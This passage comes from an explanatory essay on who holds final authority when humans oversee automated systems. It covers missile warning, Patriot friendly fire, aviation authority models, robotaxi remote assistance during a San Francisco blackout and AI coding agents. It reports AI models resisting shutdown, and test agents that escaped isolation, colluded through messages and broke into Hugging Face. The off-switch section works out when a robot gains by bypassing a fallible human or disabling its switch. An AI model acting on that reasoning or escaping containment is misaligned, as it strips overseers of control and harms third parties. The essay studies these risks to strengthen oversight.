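A single AI assessment could also remove the independent evidence that exposed the earlier alarms as false. SAC and the Pentagon noticed the November error because they could see the sensor data directly. If one program interpreted all the sensor data and sent the same picture to every command post, everyone might see the same mistake. Keeping the direct connections to the sensors would reduce this risk if officers had time to check the data.

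Training data are another problem, because no missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has ever occurred. Engineers would have to train such a system largely on simulations. Suppose half the simulated cases are attacks, and the system detects a pattern that is 99 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases. It will report a 99% probability of attack. If only 1 in 10,000 real cases is an attack, the true probability is about 1%. Engineers can correct for this, but they would have to guess how likely an attack is, and that changes with the political situation.

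An officer with four minutes left could easily defer to a screen that shows 99%. Petrov had technical training and knew enough about the satellite system to doubt it. An officer who cannot find out how a program reached its conclusion has less reason to disagree, and disagreeing would be harder still if the program had been right about hundreds of harmless alerts.

That record would also be weak evidence of safety. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD evaluated about 98 possible threats a year. At that rate, a program that wrongly confirmed 1% of them would report a false attack about once a year. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent cases without a mistake. Collecting these from real alerts would take about 300 years.

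Automation might still reduce the pressure to launch early. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leaders was lost. A few officers in a bunker remained part of the process. Leaders who trust such a system can wait out a doubtful warning, since killing them would not prevent retaliation. The National Security Archive reports that Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people and so much automation. If the system's assessment of the situation was wrong, those officers might be the only people left to stop it.

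Governments have made public commitments about human control, but no treaty had made them binding by late 2026. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement does not mention warning systems. Giving a president five minutes to accept or reject an AI system's assessment could comply with it, because the president would still make the decision. The 2022 pledge also covers the information on which the decision rests, but does not specify how much of the checking people must do themselves or how long they must have to do it.

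## Who has the final say when human and machine disagree

A warning does not help an overseer who cannot override the machine. In April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when the pilot accidentally switched on its go-around mode. According to *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), the pilot knew the autopilot's mode but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. He pushed the control column forward to keep descending. The autopilot corrected for the push, as it would for a gust of wind, by tilting the horizontal tail to raise the nose, so he pushed harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

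Overriding the machine can also be a mistake. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on airliners, instructs the crews of two converging aircraft to move in opposite directions. In July 2002, when two aircraft converged over southern Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but an air traffic controller had already told the second crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

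Many designers work from the principle that a human must always have final authority over automation. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that who should have it depends on the situation, including how much time is left.

### What happens when nobody answers

Consent control and veto control give the same result if the overseer answers correctly and in time. They differ when the overseer does not answer, because only a machine under veto control then goes ahead.

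Suppose a machine proposes an action 1,000 times and is right 900 times. An overseer who answers in time always answers correctly.

| Share of proposals answered in time | Consent control: needed actions missed | Veto control: wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 |
| 5% | 855 | 95 |

Whether a machine acts unless a human vetoes it or waits for a human's approval hardly matters when the human has plenty of time to answer, but it decides almost every case when there is very little. The machine here is right nine times out of ten, so by the same rule as for acting on a doubtful alarm, veto control is better unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. This holds however many proposals the human answers in time, although choosing the wrong kind of control does more harm when more go unanswered.

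Pilots seem to weigh similar things. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent control, mainly because it kept them in control. They moved towards veto control when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) summarises a computer simulation in which reactor operators and an automatic system had to shut off a pipe after a tube ruptured. The expected time was shortest under veto control, where the machine acts unless the operators object, but the operators' workload was lowest when the machine acted without asking and then informed them.

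Under veto control, the overseer also has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. They gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers imagined incidents to resolve together. Intervening early was hard to justify, because it reduced how many aircraft the airspace could handle, and it added to the controllers' workload. Intervening late was just as difficult.

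### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, has two control modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank.

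During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably stopped all of them. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

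In March, a British Tornado was returning from a mission when a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft. In April, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 flying over Iraq as a ballistic missile. Two interceptors destroyed it and killed the pilot.

A third incident, between these two, nearly ended the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and disabled the battery, injuring no one. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, thought the pilot had done the right thing, since he may have taken the radar for an Iraqi one.

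Patriot crews had little time. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give Iraq's Al Samoud missile a flight time of three to four minutes, and part of that passes before a battery can detect and track it. The British board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

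The slides also explain why crews might fire on weak evidence. Failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 2, firing would save lives on average even if only 1 target in 500 were a missile. This reasoning does not justify shooting down the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile threatens the radar and the soldiers near it, not a city, so the evidence needed to be much stronger.

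The target was also far more likely to be friendly than hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly shot down two of these aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of its eleven targets, which matches the 18% given by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The British board thought Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

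The Defense Science Board identified three main problems. The coded radio signals meant to identify friendly aircraft worked very badly, as they had in exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

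An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and recommended manual operation. It also urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in air defence usually means batteries cut off from their headquarters, whatever their operating mode. The British board used "autonomous" in the same sense when it listed the battery's autonomous operation among the causes of the Tornado's loss, meaning that its crew lacked information about the wider situation.

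Manual operation alone would not have been enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire based on the same wrong classification that an automatic launch would have used. Their approval added little protection because they had no separate source of information. In November 1979, by contrast, American officers dismissed a false warning of a missile attack by checking the sensor data directly.

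It is less clear who decided to fire on the Navy aircraft. The AI Incident Database, which carries The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the pilot's death as following "approval to fire". According to other accounts, the battery was in automatic mode, and officers ordered it only to make its launchers ready. If so, the system needed only ready launchers to fire, and the officers' order triggered the launch even though it was meant to leave the choice open.

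### Inagaki's model of the rejected take-off

Inagaki used a mathematical model to examine who should decide whether to stop a take-off. In the scenario, an alarm signals an engine failure as the aircraft approaches V1, the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. The pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide, and close the throttles.

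The model rests on three assumptions. The alarm may be false. The pilot may misjudge the situation or be unable to tell whether the alarm is true. For example, a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions do harm, and the amount of harm depends on the circumstances. Inagaki then compares the average harm, or *expected loss*, when the pilot decides and when the computer does, given that an alarm has sounded.

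He concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 80% of alarms are real, and the computer stops the aircraft immediately whenever an alarm sounds before V1. A correct decision made in time counts as no loss. The table compares an alarm five seconds before V1 with an alarm one second before V1.

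| | 5 s before V1 | 1 s before V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from stopping for a false alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from continuing with a failed engine | 50 | 10 |
| Loss from stopping too late, after V1 | 200 | 200 |
| Pilot takes a real alarm for a false one and continues | 2% | 2% |
| Pilot recognises a false alarm and continues | 75% | 25% |
| Pilot hesitates, then stops after V1 | 0% | 10% |
| **Expected loss if the pilot decides** | **1.3** | **21.5** |
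| **Expected loss if the computer decides** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

Continuing with a failed engine is less dangerous close to V1, because the aircraft is almost fast enough to take off safely on the remaining power. The computer loses 10 on each of the 20% of alarms that are false, an average of 2.0 at either point. At five seconds, the pilot's expected loss is

0.8 × 0.02 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.3.

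At one second, it is

0.8 × (0.10 × 200 + 0.02 × 10) + 0.2 × (0.10 × 200 + 0.65 × 10) = 21.5.

The pilot has the advantage of recognising false alarms, but this takes time. Close to V1, the pilot recognises fewer of them, and hesitating can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot would be the better choice at one second only if fewer than about 1 in 600 alarms led to a late stop.

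The expected loss also depends heavily on what a hesitating pilot eventually does. If pilots who were unsure always continued the take-off, the expected loss at one second would fall from 21.5 to 2.3, almost as low as the computer's. Training pilots to continue when in doubt could achieve most of the computer's reduction in expected loss, provided they followed the rule under pressure.

Inagaki also considered making the decision easier for the pilot by displaying "go" or "abort" instead of "engine failure". An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays helped, but people still decided less accurately than when authority could pass to the computer.

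The model starts when an alarm sounds, so it leaves out cases where the computer stops the aircraft when nothing is wrong. In the example, giving the computer authority a second before V1 reduces the expected loss by about 19.5 units per alarm. A malfunction that closed the throttles after V1 would cause a loss of 200 units, so one malfunction for every ten such alarms would cancel the benefit. If alarms this close to V1 occurred once in a million take-offs, the computer would have to malfunction in this way less than about once in ten million take-offs for the benefit to remain.

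### When the machine acts instead of warning

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar comparison for cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the accident with probability

P(computer recognises the danger) × P(it recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds properly).

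Automatic braking removes the last of the three probabilities from the formula. If they are 95%, 99% and 80%, the warning prevents 75% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. The formula assumes that the computer's two judgments fail independently.

Warning systems and automatic braking systems are equally likely to react when there is no danger, but needless braking does more harm than a needless warning because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. The computer can reduce such errors by waiting for more data. A delayed warning may leave the driver too little time to respond, but automatic brakes respond almost at once, so a system that can brake may wait for better evidence than one that can only warn.

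The time available helps to explain how much authority designers give to different systems:

| System | Time of the warning | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner ground-proximity warning | 40–60 s before a possible impact, then again at 20–30 s | Pilots |
| TCAS | 15–35 s before the closest approach | Pilots, within 5 s |
| Car collision warning | A few seconds before impact | Driver, or automatic brakes |
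| Fighter ground-collision avoidance | Just before it is too late to pull up | Computer, if the pilot has not responded |

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that when a crash is imminent, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back.

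In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during training in the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and the pilot survived. Neither an earlier warning nor requiring the pilot's consent would have helped, because the pilot could not respond.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If the tests represented real flying, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 recovery in 550 would fail. The number of pilots saved does not show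 how often the system pulls up needlessly, but test pilots and air forces would be unlikely to keep using it if it did so often.

### When the machine is the part that has failed

The strongest argument against giving a machine authority is that its sensors or software may be wrong. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor was enough for MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Inagaki adds that if a computer can take control but may fail, the people overseeing it have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

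Auto GCAS can fail too, since it depends on satellite navigation and stored maps. But it acts only when a crash seems imminent, and it stops once the aircraft is clear. Its usual mistake would be to pull up needlessly, which is less dangerous than needlessly pushing the nose down near the ground, where the aircraft may crash. There is usually open sky above, although the aircraft could hit another in a close formation. Designers can therefore give a machine authority over one action that is fairly safe even when unnecessary, without letting it control the whole flight.

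The pilot can also override Auto GCAS. The override is useful if the system pulls up when there is no danger, because the pilot then has time to react. It can't help if the system fails to pull up at the last moment, because by then the pilot has no time left.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways for a machine to block a human action. When a driver starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming up behind, *hard protection* makes the driver's car ignore the steering input for a while. *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but soft protection lets the driver override the computer when it is wrong.

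In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but were more reluctant to accept hard protection, seemingly because it stopped them from doing what they wanted. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might object more to a real system.

Giving a machine authority also makes responsibility harder to assign. US aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the flight, even if automation controls part of it. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* describes this mismatch between responsibility and control as a central theme of a talk by Pritchett. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority but too little time to use it.

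### The off-switch game

The autopilot at Nagoya resisted the pilot because of a rule that did not fit the situation. A system that plans ahead to reach a goal could resist for a more general reason, since it cannot reach the goal once someone switches it off. In tests, some current AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined when a machine would have a reason to allow a shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, it does not know for certain. It has three choices:

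1. Act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
2. Switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
3. Tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot gives an action a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits and the human knows which case applies, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, and a stopped action is worth 0. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

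More generally, the robot gains

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

by waiting, where E means the expected value. This can never be negative. It is zero if the robot is certain about *U*, because the human's decision then tells it nothing new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend designing machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to leave the off switch alone.

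This argument assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and that the human knows what that is and acts on it. Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes. In the example, if the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, so the robot should wait as long as *e* is below 46%.

The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the less human error it takes to make waiting for approval the worse choice. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 95%, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate, so the robot should bypass any human who errs more than 9.5% of the time. An overseer with only a few seconds to decide may well err that often, so shortening the decision time can remove both the human's ability to judge and the robot's reason to wait.

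*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original paper for assuming particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The result is more general, but the robot still has to estimate how reliable the human is, and a wrong estimate could lead it to bypass a competent overseer.

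Another assumption is that the human can see everything the robot can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. For example, if the robot can see that a program is safe to run, but the human sees only a worrying error message and would stop it, the robot serves their shared goal better by going ahead. In some cases, allowing limited communication between them makes the robot defer even less. This is a concern for overseers of AI agents, which may have read thousands of files that the overseers have not.

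Ryan Carey made a different objection in 2018. If programmers make a mistake in the range of goals that the robot considers possible, its uncertainty may not cover what people want, and it can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. A related objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a robot that has learned all it can from people has little left to gain from their decisions, so it stops deferring to them, even though what it learned may be wrong.

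These objections limit what the game can guarantee. It shows that having a goal does not necessarily make a machine resist shutdown. But the machine's reason to defer depends on beliefs that may be faulty, and people most need the off switch when those beliefs are wrong.

### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tried to make a machine indifferent to interruptions instead of giving it a reason to welcome them. They studied *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, describes their aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

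A program that people can switch off may learn to avoid being switched off. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching boxes from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, people switch it off and carry it in, and it earns nothing. If this happens on half its trips, fetching boxes earns only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. If it could disable its switch by taking a detour that costs 1 point, it would earn 9 points a trip and might learn to do that instead.

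Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. An *on-policy* method such as Sarsa learns how good an action is from what the program actually does afterwards, including any interruptions. An *off-policy* method such as Q-learning estimates how good an action would be if the program made the best choices afterwards. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, this makes Q-learning safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, though a simple modification can sometimes make it so.

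*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formal definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption temporarily replaces the program's own choices with others, such as "stop" or "return to base". The probability that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1 over time, but slowly enough for the program to keep exploring. The program is safely interruptible if it still learns behaviour that would eventually earn the most reward without further interruptions.

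The guarantee therefore depends on enough exploration and a very long period of learning, and it covers only what the program learns from past interruptions. A system that can plan from general knowledge might foresee a shutdown it has never experienced and act to prevent it. Indifference also gives a system no reason to protect its off switch, so it might damage the switch by accident or to save time.

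When several programs learn together, it is harder to keep human interruptions from affecting what they learn. A driverless car may learn to avoid the car in front of it because people stop that car. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* shows that even programs that learn separately can handle interruptions if they can detect them, because they can then exclude the affected experiences from their learning.

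### Giving the machine notice

Marking an interruption so that the machine can recognise it is a simple form of notice. Warning the machine beforehand may also help, much as an early takeover request helps a driver. A program moving files between two computers, for example, could use the warning to finish the current file, record what remains and release any locks. Without notice, it might leave half the files on each computer for the overseer to sort out.

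Notice can also strengthen the machine's reason to accept a stop. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting for the human's decision is worth about 8.98 to the confident robot in the off-switch game, compared with 8.5 for acting immediately. The human stops the robot in 9.5% of cases, so if an abrupt stop does damage worth 10, the value of waiting falls to about 8.03 and the robot does better by bypassing the human. If notice reduces the damage to 2, waiting is worth about 8.79 and is again the better choice.

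This reasoning applies only to a system that wants to avoid the damage and has no stronger reason to keep running. A system that is trying to avoid shutdown could use the same notice to copy itself or disable the switch. Its overseers would do better to remove the permissions it would need to do either before they announce the stop, and to give no notice if they can't.

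## When machines are too many or too fast for their overseers

An overseer with full authority to stop a machine still has to notice that it needs stopping. That is harder when the overseer watches dozens of machines at once, or when a machine finishes an action before anyone looks at it. Driverless taxis mainly cause the first problem, while AI agents often cause both.

### How a crisis uses up attention

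A driverless taxi that is unsure what to do can stop and send a question to a person at a remote centre. The average number of people busy answering is

staff needed = machines × requests per machine per hour × handling time in hours.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each request takes a person 30 seconds to handle. If each car sends 0.2 requests an hour, the requests keep about 1.7 people busy on average. If the rate rises to 6 requests per car per hour, they keep 50 people busy, even though the number of cars and the time per request haven't changed.

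On a normal day the cars get into difficulty at different times, so a centre with five people on duty has almost three times the staff it needs. In a flood or a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. If each car stands still until somebody answers, the shortage of staff quickly leaves many of them stopped.

Suppose each car drives for ten minutes between requests. Twenty people can answer 2,400 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 25 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 15. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of staff.

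| People on duty | Answers per hour | Time a car stands still per request | Share of the fleet standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,800 | 2.5 min | 20% |
| 20 | 2,400 | 15 min | 60% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 40 min | 80% |
| 5 | 600 | 90 min | 90% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume every answer still takes 30 seconds and that stopped cars do not get in each other's way.

### The San Francisco power cut

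On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis in the city to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This is consent control, so a car that gets no answer stays where it is.

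Most of the figures come from two documents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions about the day, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added the records of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

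| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights start to go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation behind the power cut find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
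| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that was the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

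Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. It had at first refused to give the number. Its representative told the commission only that a "small number" of cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The commission has not yet set out findings of its own. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposes commission rules on exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on the power cut.

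### Does the formula explain the backlog?

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that day or how long the answers took. For its 2026 investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. The formula therefore allows only a rough test.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If a person had spent 30 seconds confirming each crossing, the work would have taken about 58 hours. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February, for 3,000 cars. If a similar number were on duty in December and all had been free, they could have confirmed the crossings in about 50 minutes.

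So the number of half-minute questions can hardly explain the backlog alone. Many answers probably took much longer than 30 seconds, or few of the 70 people were available for San Francisco. At three minutes each, 7,000 confirmations would have kept all 70 busy for five hours. Someone looking through a car's cameras could easily need three minutes to judge a junction without working lights, full of impatient drivers and police directing traffic.

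Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that pictures from that evening also showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may then have to free one car before they can help the next, which is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate request. A blocked car may also send a new request, so a slow answer can create more work.

More staff might have helped, but Waymo also had time to avoid needing them. About five hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests. The cars were operating adequately during those hours, so nobody at Waymo had an obvious reason to withdraw them. A rule such as "park the fleet if a tenth of the city's signals fail" would have given staff a reason to act. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly called the event an "operational management failure"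 rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. came too late to clear the streets quickly, because most of the cars still had to drive through the same dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space. Reports of stuck cars peaked after the suspension. For a taxi fleet, the system's own response can therefore take hours.

### The shortage spreads

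Waymo's backlog also took up the time of the city's emergency dispatchers. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. Meanwhile, they were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff had called Waymo again at 5:55 p.m., 27 minutes after their first call, to ask when someone would come. At a fire that evening, a Waymo car blocked a street that a second fire crew needed, and a dispatcher who called to have it moved was still on hold ten minutes later.

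Stopping is a safe state for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe for a car in front of an ambulance, or for dozens of cars at junctions during an emergency. A designer who tests one car at a time would probably miss this. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that a company that mishandles a power cut should have to prove to regulators that it can handle an earthquake.

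Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask less often. The second change is probably more valuable, because it reduces the number of requests instead of only reporting the increase. It also gives the cars more freedom to proceed through junctions that no person has checked. Neither change would help with every problem that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, tow trucks had to remove Waymo cars that had run out of power in heavy traffic.

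Fast answers can also be wrong. The Senate report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. A centre that answers faster to clear its backlog may therefore reduce delays but make more mistakes.

### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents have a similar choice between answering many questions and letting the agent continue. A coding agent may ask permission before it changes a file or runs a program. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests.

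A 93% approval rate does not show how carefully users check an agent's requests. An attentive user with a reliable agent might approve that many, and so might someone who clicks "yes" without reading. If users rejected 7% of requests at random, they would stop only 7% of the harmful actions. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the rejected actions were the harmful ones.

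Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5%. These users were moving from consent control to veto control, which spares them many requests for approval. But they must be watching when the agent makes a mistake, and the data do not show whether they interrupted before or after a mistake did damage.

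A developer who uses an agent all day can at least see what it is doing, but companies also run thousands of agents in training and testing, often with nobody watching individual agents. If one of these agents does something harmful, people may find out only when they examine the records or a victim complains.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the tests to run in isolation from the internet. The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lists a series of earlier signs:

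| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team at OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they shut it down | 6 before |
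| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the internet | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and starts containment | 9 after |
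| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | 10 after |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks | 38 after |

Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that after the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

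Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face therefore stopped the break-in a week before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it. Containment on 20 July still mattered because, as Redwood Research (2026) notes, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July.

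METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, so the only account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

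### Too many messages, or nobody reading them?

Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours. Almost all the investigators' data came from the week of 7 to 13 July, so three or four people working round the clock could have kept up. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place over four and a half days. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take 1,467 hours, so keeping up would have required about 14 people on duty throughout.

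A company of OpenAI's size can manage numbers this large, but nobody knew which messages and actions to read. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of agent runs. A person who spent five minutes on each of a million runs would need about 42 years of full-time work. A program therefore has to find a suspicious group of agents before people can examine it.

Even a correct alert may not lead to action. On 27 June, the responders found the source within OpenAI's own hacking test, where an agent that behaves like an attacker may be doing what it is supposed to do, so their advice was understandable. But the agents had already been using the internet without permission in May, and the responders might have decided differently if they had connected the two events. OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the message board or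 understand its significance.

### What earlier notice would have allowed

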